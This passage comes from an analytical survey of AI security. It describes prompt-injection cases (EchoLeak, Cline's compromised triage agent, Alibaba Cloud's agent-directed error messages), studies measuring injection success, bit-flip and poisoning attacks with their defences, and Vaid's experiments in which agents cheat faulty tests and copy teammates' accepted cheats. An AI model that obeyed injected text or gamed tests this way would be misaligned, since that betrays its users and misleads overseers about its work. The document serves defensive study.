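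The attack could reach anything in the model's context, which included the conversation so far and whatever Copilot had retrieved. This didn't include all of a company's files, since the search brings in only a selection for each question. The attack as described discloses data without altering it, although Ravia writes of a complete compromise of Copilot's "data integrity". *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry for the flaw from Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, also describes disclosure and lists a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

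Willison (2025) calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He attributes them all to the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these prevents this kind of theft, but not every kind of harm. For example, an agent that can delete files can do damage without access to private data or a way to send information out.

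Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw became public on 11 June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that, according to Microsoft, nobody had exploited it in the wild. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that one email could defeat a widely used product's defences, but not that criminals were doing so. A year later, in *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), Microsoft announced another Copilot flaw with the same technical classification and the same consequence, so the 2025 patch had not ended the problem.

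### From a bug report to a software release

An intruder got through at Cline, a company that makes a programming agent, according to its *Post-mortem* (2026). In December 2025, Cline set up an AI agent to sort the *issues* (bug reports and requests) that people post on its page on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Any GitHub user could open an issue, and the agent that read it could run commands on the temporary machine it ran on.

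The sorting process could read the company's code and write to issues, but it couldn't change the code. It did share a cache, a store of files kept for reuse, with the process that built the nightly releases. Someone who took over the sorting agent could tamper with the cache, and the release process would then run the tampered files. That process held the credentials for publishing Cline's software.

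The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. The company did nothing until Khan made it public on 9 February, and then removed the sorting process within 30 minutes. It also began replacing the exposed credentials, but deleted the wrong one and left an exposed one working. On 17 February, someone used that credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program.

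The altered version installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, on the user's computer. This version was available for about eight hours and was downloaded roughly 4,000 times, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). The damage was small because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the intruder changed nothing else, but the same credential would have let the intruder publish something much worse.

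The headline about the issue title goes a little beyond the evidence. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got the credential, though the most likely route was through the sorting agent. A timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* shows that an account opened an issue containing an injection on 28 January, while the flaw was still there. The attack also depended on a human mistake, because it would have failed if the company had deleted the right credential.

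### How text gains authority between stages

Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Weird Machine Compositors*, use the term *trust laundering* for how outside text gains trust as it passes through platforms that chain automated steps together. Each stage treats its input as being as trustworthy as the stage's own surroundings. The text loses the record of its origin when one stage passes it to the next, and by the end it can direct actions that use the owner's credentials, even though nobody decided to trust its source.

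Two stages that each work as intended can therefore be unsafe together. One stage might pass on exactly what a visitor typed, while another carries out whatever the workflow's owner asks. If the second takes its input from the first, a visitor can give orders as the owner, and testing either stage alone would not reveal the problem. Cline's release process, for example, reused files from its own cache. This is normal, but it became dangerous because a stage that strangers could influence could also write to that cache.

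How much difference the position of a text makes is something researchers have measured. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, gave a programming agent the same task and the same malicious text each time, and changed only how the text reached it. The figures are attack success rates:

| Where the agent met the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| In a debugging file that was already there | 8.9% | 2.2% |
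| In a log from the running software | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| In an error report triggered by the agent's own action | 93.3% | 97.8% |

All six figures are multiples of 1/45, so each probably comes from 45 trials. That is a small sample, but the gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

An agent needs error reports to repair a program. Fu and colleagues distinguish between the authority to diagnose and the authority to act. A service can be a legitimate source of information about its own faults without having any authority over the files and passwords on a developer's computer. The agents tended to treat the authority to diagnose as if it included the authority to act.

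In the main experiment, which used five models and ten attacks, the attacker succeeded in 94.8% of 3,000 trials. The success rate was lower against two commercial programming agents, at 61.3% for Codex and 58.7% for Claude Code, and depended strongly on how the request was worded. That fits Ye and colleagues' suspicion that models recognise familiar attacks more than they track where text came from. In all these trials, the attacker already controlled a service that the agent had to use, so the rates are little guide to how often a stray web page would succeed. The researchers also showed that a misled agent could leave the malicious text in a new file, where it later influenced a fresh agent.

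A similar case occurred outside the laboratory in December 2026, involving Alibaba Cloud. Error responses from its service contained instructions for AI agents to hand over information about the user's computer and the agents' own operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). Alibaba Cloud described this as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop returning such prompts.

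The developer who reported the responses supplied none of the information, and there is no evidence that any agent did. One other user couldn't reproduce the behaviour, but the developer's checks indicated that the text came from the provider, over a connection with a valid certificate. An agent that checked only whether the sender was genuine would have found nothing wrong. To catch the problem, it would also have needed to consider whether a cloud provider is entitled to that information.

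### How common are real attacks?

Of these three cases, only Cline's involved an intruder. EchoLeak was the work of researchers, and the Alibaba prompts came from the service itself. Individual incidents like these can't show how common injection attacks are. Google tried to get a better estimate by scanning Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. The researchers searched for known injection phrases, had a language model classify the results, and reviewed those by hand.

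Most of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection. Many of the genuine injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or requests that AI systems stay away from the site. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but these were mostly crude and looked like experiments by individual site owners. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

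Google gave no absolute count, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The scan also leaves out most social media and private email, which EchoLeak used, and it can miss injections with unfamiliar wording. Its main limitation is that it counts only attempts, so it doesn't show how many agents read these pages or followed the instructions in them.

Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. Google expected this because agents have become more valuable targets and attackers can use agents themselves to cut costs. So far, there is strong evidence that these attacks can work, but much weaker evidence about how often they do.

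### Cheating that spreads without an attacker

Agents also pick up behaviour from one another when nobody has injected an instruction. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty and failed correct code. They could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which their instructions forbade.

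When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of each member's code, labelled as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The example was not the only cause. In the first round, before there was anything in the record, 33% of the team agents had already cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. A further experiment separated the effect of the example by varying the number of accepted cheats in the record:

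| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single example therefore had a very large effect in all three models. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the models' ranking may depend on the setting, since another 2026 study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model.

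An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one in the record also cheated. Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, which would explain why they copied it much more often than the same code labeled as rejected. A cheat also gives agents a method, even when it is rejected, because it shows them working code that passes a test no honest solution can pass.

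Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far one agent's cheating could spread. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, with no labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share of cheaters after three rounds was only 12%.

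### How copying differs from obeying

An injected command tells the agent to do something that serves the sender. Vaid's cheating agents were instead pursuing their own assigned task, and a teammate's code showed them an easier way to complete it. In the experiment that shows this most clearly, the cheating teammate also sent a message endorsing the cheat, but about as many agents cheated with the message (53 of 84) as without it (54 of 84). An honest teammate's warning reduced the number to 18, so the agents weren't simply ignoring messages.

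Copying also doesn't give anyone the control that an injection does. An attacker can write a command for anything the agent is able to do, whereas a copied behaviour spreads because it helps the agents that copy it. The copied behaviour also did not always last, since all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. In another experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation. The rate was 39% for fresh agents that received only written notes and 32% for agents without that history.

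Defences against injection would mostly miss this. A filter that looks for instructions would find only code, and a design that stops agents from treating data as commands would still let them read their teammates' work, because a shared record exists for that purpose. But the trust between stages is similar to that in an injection attack. An automatic check accepted code it should have refused, and later agents took the acceptance as guidance about what was allowed.

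Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the experiments don't show how often such a chain would start in ordinary use. But a chain can start without a planted cheat. In a Google DeepMind study reported by the technology site tbreak, 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures, and one found a hole in the program that checked the proofs. Fake solutions spread through the agents' shared library to all the remaining problems within 27 minutes. Other agents inspected the fakes, warned their peers and filed complaints without human prompting.

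Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes from several recent cases that safety properties often fail to carry over from single agents to groups. Vaid's results support this for one kind of misconduct. GPT-4.1 broke the rule 9% of the time without an accepted cheat in view and 86% of the time with one. A developer who tested only the first condition would have had no reason to expect the higher rate.

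## Does exploit theory describe these attacks or only resemble them?

Flipped bits, poisoned documents and injected instructions can all give an attacker more control than the corruption itself contains, as the flip in the linked-list server did. Exploit theory explains the server exactly. To explain the AI attacks as well, each of its terms has to correspond to something in a model or an agent. The table applies Dullien's terms to all three, with the server for comparison:

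| Term | Linked-list server | Flipped weight bits | Poisoned data | Injected instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended machine | A store that gives out a secret only for its password | The model with the weights its developer released | The model that clean data would have produced | An agent that treats outside text as information and never obeys it |
| Weird state | A pointer leads into the middle of an entry | The weights differ from the released ones | Nobody knows how to recognise one in the weights | Probably none inside the model |
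| Attacker's instructions | Passwords sent after the flip | Ordinary prompts, if the attacker can send any | Inputs that contain the trigger | The injected text and any text that follows it |
| Security property that breaks | Nobody does better than guessing | Only the developer decides how the model behaves | Outsiders don't choose what the model learns to do | Only authorised people direct the agent |

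Only the server's column is exact, because Dullien wrote out the server's intended machine in full and could prove things about it. The other three columns contain informal descriptions, some of which turn out to be inaccurate when examined closely.

### Attacks as programs

The idea from exploit theory that carries over best is that sending input is a form of programming. Dullien points out that the developer of any piece of software sees the code and the contents of memory as a program that works on the input, while an attacker can see the input as a program that works on the contents of memory. The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, and the difference starts to matter only when the software enters a weird state. With a language model, the second description is almost literal, because people get it to do things by writing to it.

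*What is the AGI in Offensive Security?* (Cho, 2026) applies this idea to hacking in general. It models the target as a state machine and the attacker's strategy as a procedure that reads everything the target has output so far and picks the next input. Prompt injection fits this description, but so does guessing passwords at a login page, which is one of Cho's examples. Because the description covers every attack, fitting it is not evidence that prompt injection has anything special in common with memory corruption.

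LangSec predicts more specifically that security problems will follow when a program accepts inputs its designer never meant to allow. Language models accept such inputs. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) rewrote ordinary passages as strings that look like noise to people, and found that models could still understand them. Models fine-tuned on instructions in this form did about as well as models fine-tuned on normal text. Models therefore accept a larger language than the one their users write in, and a human reviewer can't read some of it.

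### Structured outputs and tool calls

*AI Security is a LangSec Problem* (von Hippel and Miyazono, 2025) makes the most direct case for treating AI security as a problem in exploit theory. It focuses on the software around the model. Developers often want *structured output*, text in a fixed format that another program can read, such as a list of named fields. A *tool call* is similar text that names a tool and the values to use with it. A parser has to read both, and LangSec researchers have spent more than a decade studying how parsers fail.

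An attacker who can influence the model's output can therefore attack the parser that reads it. Von Hippel and Miyazono observe that developers have usually built these parsers one feature at a time, with little thought for security, and run them next to the application's main code with no isolation.

Two known attacks fit language-theoretic security (LangSec) well. In one, a prompt injection makes the model write a harmful database command, and the database tool executes whatever the model wrote. A tool that accepted only a small, safe set of commands would have rejected it. In the other, hidden characters in a configuration file make a programming assistant read something different from what a person sees on the screen. Browsers and a certificate library similarly read different names from the same certificate.

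To find out how common such software is, von Hippel and Miyazono asked Maitai, a company that hosts language models, to analyse its customers' traffic. About 21% of requests involved structured output and 33% involved tool calls, with little overlap, so roughly half involved one or the other. This is decent evidence, but only about one company's customers.

Their survey of five founders of start-ups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator is much weaker. Four used structured output, four had security concerns, and one had written a custom parser. Von Hippel and Miyazono call the results anecdotal at best. If anything, the answers slightly weaken the worry about improvised parsers, since most of the founders relied on established ones. But the argument doesn't depend on the survey, because a parser that reads text an attacker can influence is open to the usual attacks regardless of how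 many companies use one.

Exploit theory applies directly to these parsers. A designer can specify which outputs a parser should accept, and a malformed output can push the parser into a weird state. But most of the injections in the previous section did not need a parser to fail. An agent that emails a file to a stranger, for example, makes a well-formed request. A grammar can exclude malformed requests, but it can't separate the well-formed requests a user wanted from the ones they didn't. Von Hippel and Miyazono also call for rules about what tools may do, such as one that a database tool never deletes anything. That rule would block a harmful deletion even if the request was well formed.

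### What would a model's specification be?

Dullien's framework sorts a computer's states by comparing them with the intended machine, which nobody knows how to specify for a language model. Dullien seems to agree. *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* (2025), on his blog ADD / XOR / ROL, describes a model as a function that generates sequences of words. Developers want it to avoid certain sequences but can't define them mathematically, so they train it with examples and counterexamples. Anyone with the model can calculate how likely it is to produce a given sequence, but limiting the total risk would require adding up the probabilities of all the undesirable sequences, and no list of them exists.

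Ordinary programs have this problem too. *The Good, the Bad, and the Weird* (2018), from the security company Trail of Bits, argues that a weird machine is hard to identify if nobody knows what the program's "contract" allows. For ordinary programs, though, a patient engineer could often work out the contract.

For flipped bits, the developer's released weights can easily stand in for a specification. Any other set of weights is then a fault, and comparing them with the released file would reveal it. But this makes the category of weird states far too broad, a criticism Paykin and colleagues made of Dullien's definition. Flipping the lowest fraction bit of a single weight would count as entering a weird state, even if it never changed the model's answers.

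The substitute doesn't work against poisoning, because the poisoned weights are the ones the developer released. The natural comparison is with the model that the same training would have produced from clean data. Researchers can train that model in an experiment, but a developer who doesn't know which documents are poisoned cannot. Even if the developer could, a difference in weights between the two models would not be a sign of poisoning, because two clean training runs with different random starting weights also produce different final weights.

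Closer inspection of the weights may not help either. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that a company that obfuscates a network, or scrambles it to hide how it works, could also plant a backdoor that nobody could detect even with full access to the weights. The network would be indistinguishable from an honest one obfuscated in the same way. Someone who can only add documents to a training set has much less control, so the result doesn't show that poisoning is undetectable. But it does mean that, under the same assumptions, no practical test can separate clean weights from corrupted ones in every network.

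### Specifying the agent instead

It is easier to say what an agent should do than what a model should do, because people can often say who may give the agent orders and what it may disclose. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, use the example of an instruction to delete a certain file. The words are identical whether a user is tidying up or an attacker is destroying data. What differs is the context, including what the user asked for, what the agent has done so far and who has permission to access what. Siu and colleagues consider an action secure only if it has four properties:

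- *Task alignment:* the agent is pursuing a goal that its user authorised.
- *Action alignment:* the action serves that goal.
- *Source authorization:* the instruction came from an authenticated source.
- *Data isolation:* information goes only where permissions allow.

An injection through an email or web page violates source authorization and action alignment. On this view, whether an action is secure depends on its context, so nobody could establish security by examining the model alone.

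Dullien's framework could accommodate this by counting the context as part of the system's state. The software would then have to identify which piece of text caused each action and where that text came from. Siu and colleagues define functions that would provide this information, but present them as theoretical requirements and don't claim that anyone can compute them perfectly.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) comes closest to supplying an intended machine. It uses a method developed for *speculative execution*, in which a processor runs some instructions before it knows whether it will need them. A program is secure on such a processor if it leaks nothing beyond what it would leak when run in the normal order. Dongol compares an agent with a *reference agent*, which has the same plan and safety checks but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The agent is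 secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn from the reference agent.

Suppose an assistant sends its user's availability to anyone who asks for a meeting. If an injected instruction makes it send this information, Dongol doesn't count that as a leak, because a genuine request would have revealed the same thing. Sending a password-reset code as well would be a leak, because the reference agent never sends the code. Dullien's proof for the flat array uses the same kind of comparison, in which a corruption matters only if it gives the attacker more than ordinary inputs would.

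Dongol checked the theory with a computer proof assistant and proved or refuted the security of 25 small example agents. The method works only for agents whose plan is fixed before they read any untrusted text. In a typical agent, the model chooses each step as it goes, so a reference agent has no fixed plan to follow. The method also covers only leaks, so it would miss an injection that made an agent delete files.

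### An injection without a weird state

Even if an agent's specification were complete, an injection might not put the model into a weird state. Code injection defeats a well-defined boundary between code and data. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) points out that language models blur this boundary by design, and that the blurring is central to what they can do. A model that follows an injected instruction does the same kind of computation as when it follows its user's instructions, and no memory cell contains a value that it shouldn't.

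In *Our misuse of "Turing completeness" and "weird machine" is harmful and confusing*, Dullien complains that researchers have called many surprising computations weird machines, even when the system was being used as designed. He also excludes attacks that rely on a missing authentication check from the term. Both points seem to apply to prompt injection. The model follows instructions, as its developer intended, and nothing reliably checks whether the person who wrote them was authorized to give them.

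An injection can start with a model that is working as intended and still push the pipeline around it into a state that nobody intended. In the most likely account of the attack on Cline, a stranger used an agent to tamper with files that the company's release process then ran. Nobody had planned for a stranger to supply those files, so it is reasonable to call this a weird state.

### The confused deputy

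An older idea may describe injection better. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The staff gave its compiler permission to write to the compiler's own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records because it had permission to write there.

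The code ran as written, and no memory was corrupted. Hardy says the code was correct at first and became wrong only when the staff gave the compiler its extra permission. From then on, the compiler had authority from both the user and the staff, and no way to specify which it was using.

Hardy's solution was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. Instead of typing the debugging file's name, the user would give the compiler a capability for it. A user without access to the billing records could not give the compiler a capability for them.

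An agent that obeys an email is much like the compiler. It has its user's access rights, acts on a stranger's text, and doesn't reliably keep the two apart. The confused deputy problem explains why this is dangerous even when no state is corrupted.

In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk give what they describe as the first formal definition of a program free of confused deputy attacks. They relate this definition to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted data can influence things that should depend only on trusted data.

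Hardy's user could choose only a file name, but an attacker who injects an instruction also chooses what the agent does. Partly for this reason, an agent is harder to repair than the compiler. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A programmer can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that nobody can completely fix a language model in this way, because it has no built-in distinction between instructions and data.

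David C therefore considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous, because it suggests that a complete fix exists. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches led to safer defaults. David C warns that a similar wave of breaches may follow if developers build language models into most applications without planning for injection. The claim that no complete fix is possible is a judgement about current models, and elsewhere in the article David C says only that there is "a good chance" it is true.

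The confused deputy fits the other two attacks much less well. A model with flipped or poisoned weights may misuse its user's authority, but not because it mistook one person's request for another's.

### Why Turing-completeness is the wrong test

Some mathematical results seem to support the idea that a prompt turns a model into a weird machine. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that prompting is Turing-complete, meaning that a single transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt.

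To prove this, they designed a very simple programming language. Its instructions move along two tapes of 0s and 1s, write a digit, jump to another instruction depending on the current digit, or stop. The prompt contains a program in this language. The transformer carries out the program one step at a time and records each step, so that it can work out from the record what the tapes contain and which instruction comes next. If a Turing machine, a simple theoretical model of a computer, needs *t* steps for a task, the transformer needs at most a constant multiple of *t* × log *t* steps.

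Qiu and colleagues built this transformer for the proof rather than training it. They assume exact arithmetic and let it write as many steps as it needs. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) show in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* that even language models with random weights can carry out any computation if their output is fed back to them. On this account, training adds no computing power but improves what they call *programmability*, the ease of finding a prompt that produces the desired behaviour.

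These results make Turing-completeness a poor test of whether an attack is dangerous. A model with random weights passes the test, as does a leading assistant, but an attacker would gain little from a random model connected to a mailbox. A program that can only send one confidential file to any address it receives is not Turing-complete, yet it would be a serious security hole.

Dullien made this objection in his 2018 post, long before anyone applied the test to prompts. He pointed out that Turing-completeness is easy to achieve. With unlimited memory, a machine needs only one instruction, one that subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere in the program if the result is not zero. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, an online catalogue of systems that can unexpectedly carry out any computation, takes the opposing view and warns that such accidents often lead to serious security problems.

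Dullien's test is which states an attacker can reach. For an agent, that depends on the messages it can send, the files it can change and the accounts it can use. A model's computational power gives it access to none of these, so the proofs about prompting don't settle whether exploit theory describes these attacks. Programmability is more relevant because it concerns how easily an attacker can get the behaviour they want. Training that makes a model easier for users to instruct can also make it easier for attackers to instruct.

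### How programmable is each attack?

Injected instructions give the attacker the most freedom after the first corruption. The attacker can use ordinary language to request anything the agent's tools and permissions allow, and the agent works out the details. An attacker who can send only one email, as in EchoLeak, has to decide everything in advance, but one who can keep putting text where the agent will read it can adjust each instruction to what has happened so far.

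Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* treats injection as the start of a longer attack. Later stages include *persistence*, which keeps the attack going after the first contact, and *command and control*, which lets the attacker keep sending new instructions for anything the agent's permissions allow.

An attacker who poisons training data usually has to choose the behaviour before training, and the trigger then controls only when it happens. The backdoor that produces gibberish can't be programmed at all. But an attacker can plant a behaviour that leads to something programmable, such as dropping the model's refusals or starting software that runs the attacker's commands. In the second case, the model issues a single command to start the software, and the attacker then programs the user's computer through it.

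Attackers can generally do the least with flipped weight bits. A flip changes the function the model computes, and the new function then stays the same until someone reloads the weights or causes another flip. In the linked-list server, the attacker's second input after the flip built on the damage done by the first input. Prompts to a damaged model can't do this, because they change the text in its context but not its weights.

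The main exception is the attack that used bit flips to remove a model's refusals, though the model already had the ability to carry out harmful requests. A bit flip in a graphics card's page tables can give an attacker full control of the machine, but that is an ordinary memory attack on a computer that happens to be running a model.

Flipping a weight is the least programmable of these attacks, but it best fits Dullien's definition of a weird state. A flipped weight is an unplanned state caused by a hardware fault, one of the sources Dullien lists, though it usually gives the attacker little to program. An injected instruction gives the attacker much more to program, but the model may never enter a weird state. In conventional memory attacks, the attacker's inputs gain their extra power only after the program has entered a weird state. A language model already takes instructions in ordinary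 language, so an attacker can program it without corrupting it first.

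## Can a design bound what one corrupted bit, document or passage can change?

Dullien's flat array makes a single flipped bit nearly useless to an attacker, whatever their goal. Researchers have looked for similar protection for the memory that holds a model's weights, its training data and the passages it reads. Some of their designs guarantee protection, but only up to a certain number of corruptions.

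### Error-correcting memory

*Error-correcting memory*, or ECC, stores a few check bits with every block of data. The usual kind allows only certain patterns of data and check bits, any two of which differ in at least four places. What the hardware can do about an error depends on how many bits in the block have flipped:

- One flip leaves the block one step from the original pattern and at least three steps from every other valid pattern, so the hardware restores the original.
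- Two flips can leave the block equally close to several valid patterns. The hardware detects the error but can't correct it.
- Three flips can leave the block one step from a wrong pattern. The hardware then "corrects" it to a false value and reports nothing amiss.

These limits apply to each block rather than to the whole model, so ECC would correct all 50 flips in the attack on shopping agents if no two fell in the same block.

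After GPUHammer, Nvidia urged customers to turn on ECC (The Hacker News, 2025). The GPUHammer researchers noted that ECC can slow a card down and reduce its usable memory, according to SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against Nvidia GPU*. ECC stopped both GPUHammer and GPUBreach, according to a security notice from OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for research.

About a year later, that advice was no longer enough. *GPUThor* (2026) describes a stronger Rowhammer attack on four Nvidia workstation cards, which causes up to 23,500 times as many bit flips per gigabyte as GPUHammer. On the most vulnerable card, it caused about 94,000 flips in four memory banks with ECC off. All but about 600 were the only flip in their 16-byte block, so ECC could have corrected them. The rest were in 306 blocks with two flips, which ECC can detect but not correct, and two blocks with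 three flips, which it would miss.

The GPUThor attack let an ordinary program take full control of the computer even with error correction (ECC) on, The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports. When ECC detects an error, it keeps programs from using the false value, but an attacker can still cause disruption by triggering such errors. On one card, detected errors forced a reset about every two hours, which killed every program running on it, according to TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026).

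Nvidia now recommends combining ECC with other protections, including hardware isolation that limits which parts of the computer's main memory a card can reach. ECC is still worth having because it corrects the great majority of flips, but it works best when flips are rare and scattered, and GPUThor made them common enough to fall in the same block.

### Checks on stored weights

An operator can also compute a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the weights, and compare it with the hash of the released file. A cryptographic hash of the whole file will detect any changed bit, however the attacker chose it, but only at the next check, and each check has to read billions of weights. Like any comparison with the released weights, a hash can't detect poisoning.

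Several published defences protect only part of a model, which can leave the model vulnerable. Models with 8-bit weights store a few other numbers more precisely, including *biases*, the constants that a layer adds to its results. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) simulated flips in these more precise numbers in six image and speech models and four language models. Depending on the model, 81.5% to 100% of runs reduced performance to the level of random guessing, and a successful run typically needed at most 24 flips.

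They also carried out the attack with real bit flips in a server's DDR4 memory. The median accuracy of all ten models fell to no more than 2.2 percentage points above random guessing. The attacker can only disrupt the models, but doesn't need to know their weights.

The single-flip attack on language models had already shown the same weakness. One flip was enough in 11 of 14 tests when Guo and colleagues could change only the 8-bit weights, and in all 14 when they could also change the more precise numbers.

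Abumandour and colleagues explain why several existing defences would miss their attack:

| Defence | What it does | What it leaves open, according to Abumandour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR | Protects the top bits of 8-bit weights | The more precise numbers |
| In-place ECC | Corrects errors in 8-bit weights | The biases |
| HASHTAG | Hashes the layers that earlier attacks would choose | Attacks that choose differently |
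| NeuroPots | Lures earlier attacks to decoy weights and checks those | Attacks that ignore the decoys |
| HammerDodger and ObfusBFA | Move the weights from time to time, so that a planned flip misses | Attacks that don't need to hit an exact bit |
| BitShield | Protects the program code that certain compilers generate for a model | Models that run in general-purpose software such as PyTorch |

The people who made the arguments in the table were presenting a rival attack, and they reasoned from each defence's design without testing it. Most of the arguments are still convincing, because a check can't detect a change in a number it never reads. BitShield's focus on code is also reasonable, since GPUBreach ruined image models by changing one branch in a code library.

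### Limits on ranges

A *range limit* rejects or trims values outside those a model normally uses. If a layer's weights run from −1 to 1, the limit catches any flip that makes a weight enormous, and no flip it accepts can change a weight by more than 2.

Limiting the range of the weights doesn't limit the numbers they multiply or the sensitivity of later layers. The single-flip attack on language models kept every changed weight within its layer's normal range, so a check on weight ranges would not have flagged it.

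A defence called Ranger instead caps *activations*, the numbers that layers pass to one another, at the largest value each layer produced on a sample of the training data. Abumandour and colleagues added Ranger to their six image and speech models, and the attack succeeded just as often. Models that use 8-bit arithmetic already cap these numbers, and Ranger's limits matched the existing ones in 91% of the layers.

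Much stricter limits reduced the attack's success rate from 89.8% to 66.5% in one model, but the rate stayed at 96.8% or higher in the other five. A number stuck at the top of its normal range for every input can do a lot of damage without leaving that range.

Aegis answers each input from a randomly chosen point in the network, so a flip in a late layer affects only some of the answers. With Aegis, an older attack needed up to 38.4 times as many flips. Against the new attack, the median number of flips rose only from 4 to 6 in the model tested, because most of the targeted numbers were in early layers that nearly every answer depends on. Training Aegis against the new attack raised the median to 10.

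Keeping the memory of different programs physically apart would prevent any Rowhammer attack between them. One such design, Citadel, uses 7.2% more memory on average, while another, ZebRAM, uses up to 50% more.

### Training many models and letting them vote

A poisoned document normally influences the whole model. To avoid this, *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts and trains one model on each. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on its content, so adding one example never moves another. The models vote on the answer. An added example reaches only one model, so *k* poisoned examples can change at most *k* votes.

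Suppose 100 models vote 61 to 39. The most a poisoned example can do is turn one vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After ten poisoned examples, the vote is still 51 to 49. An eleventh could produce a tie, which a fixed rule would then settle. In general, the answer can't change as long as the number of added or removed examples is no more than

(winner's votes − runner-up's votes) / 2, rounded down.

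If the runner-up would win a tie, the gap counts as one vote smaller. Altering an existing example effectively removes it from one part and adds it to another, so it can affect two votes. In the 61-to-39 case, the guarantee therefore covers ten added examples but only five altered ones.

The proof makes no assumption about what the poison contains or what the attacker wants, and it applies to the votes a developer sees. If models that might be poisoned vote 61 to 39, the developer can conclude that ten added examples didn't decide the result, though the answer may still be wrong for other reasons.

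The cost is that each model learns from much less data. Levine and Feizi measured this on handwritten digits and on small photographs in ten categories:

| Task | Number of models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Added or removed examples that at least half the test images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
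| Photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None, as accuracy is below half |

With more models, the gap between the top two answers can be larger, but the models also make more mistakes. For the photographs, 250 models gave a weaker guarantee than 50.

Aggregation defenses lose more accuracy on harder tasks. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) used 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A single model was right 52.5% of the time, three voting models 35.9%, and sixteen 18.3%. Computing time was less of a problem. Training all sixteen models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for the single large model, because the models were made smaller as their number grew. But classifying the test images took about six to eight times as long.

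### What happens beyond the guarantee

With sixteen models, the guarantee can never cover more than eight poisoned examples. Wang and Feizi planted backdoors with many more, using either a large, visible trigger or a tiny one:

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Attack success rate, single model | Attack success rate, sixteen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 32 | 70.3% | 22.5% |
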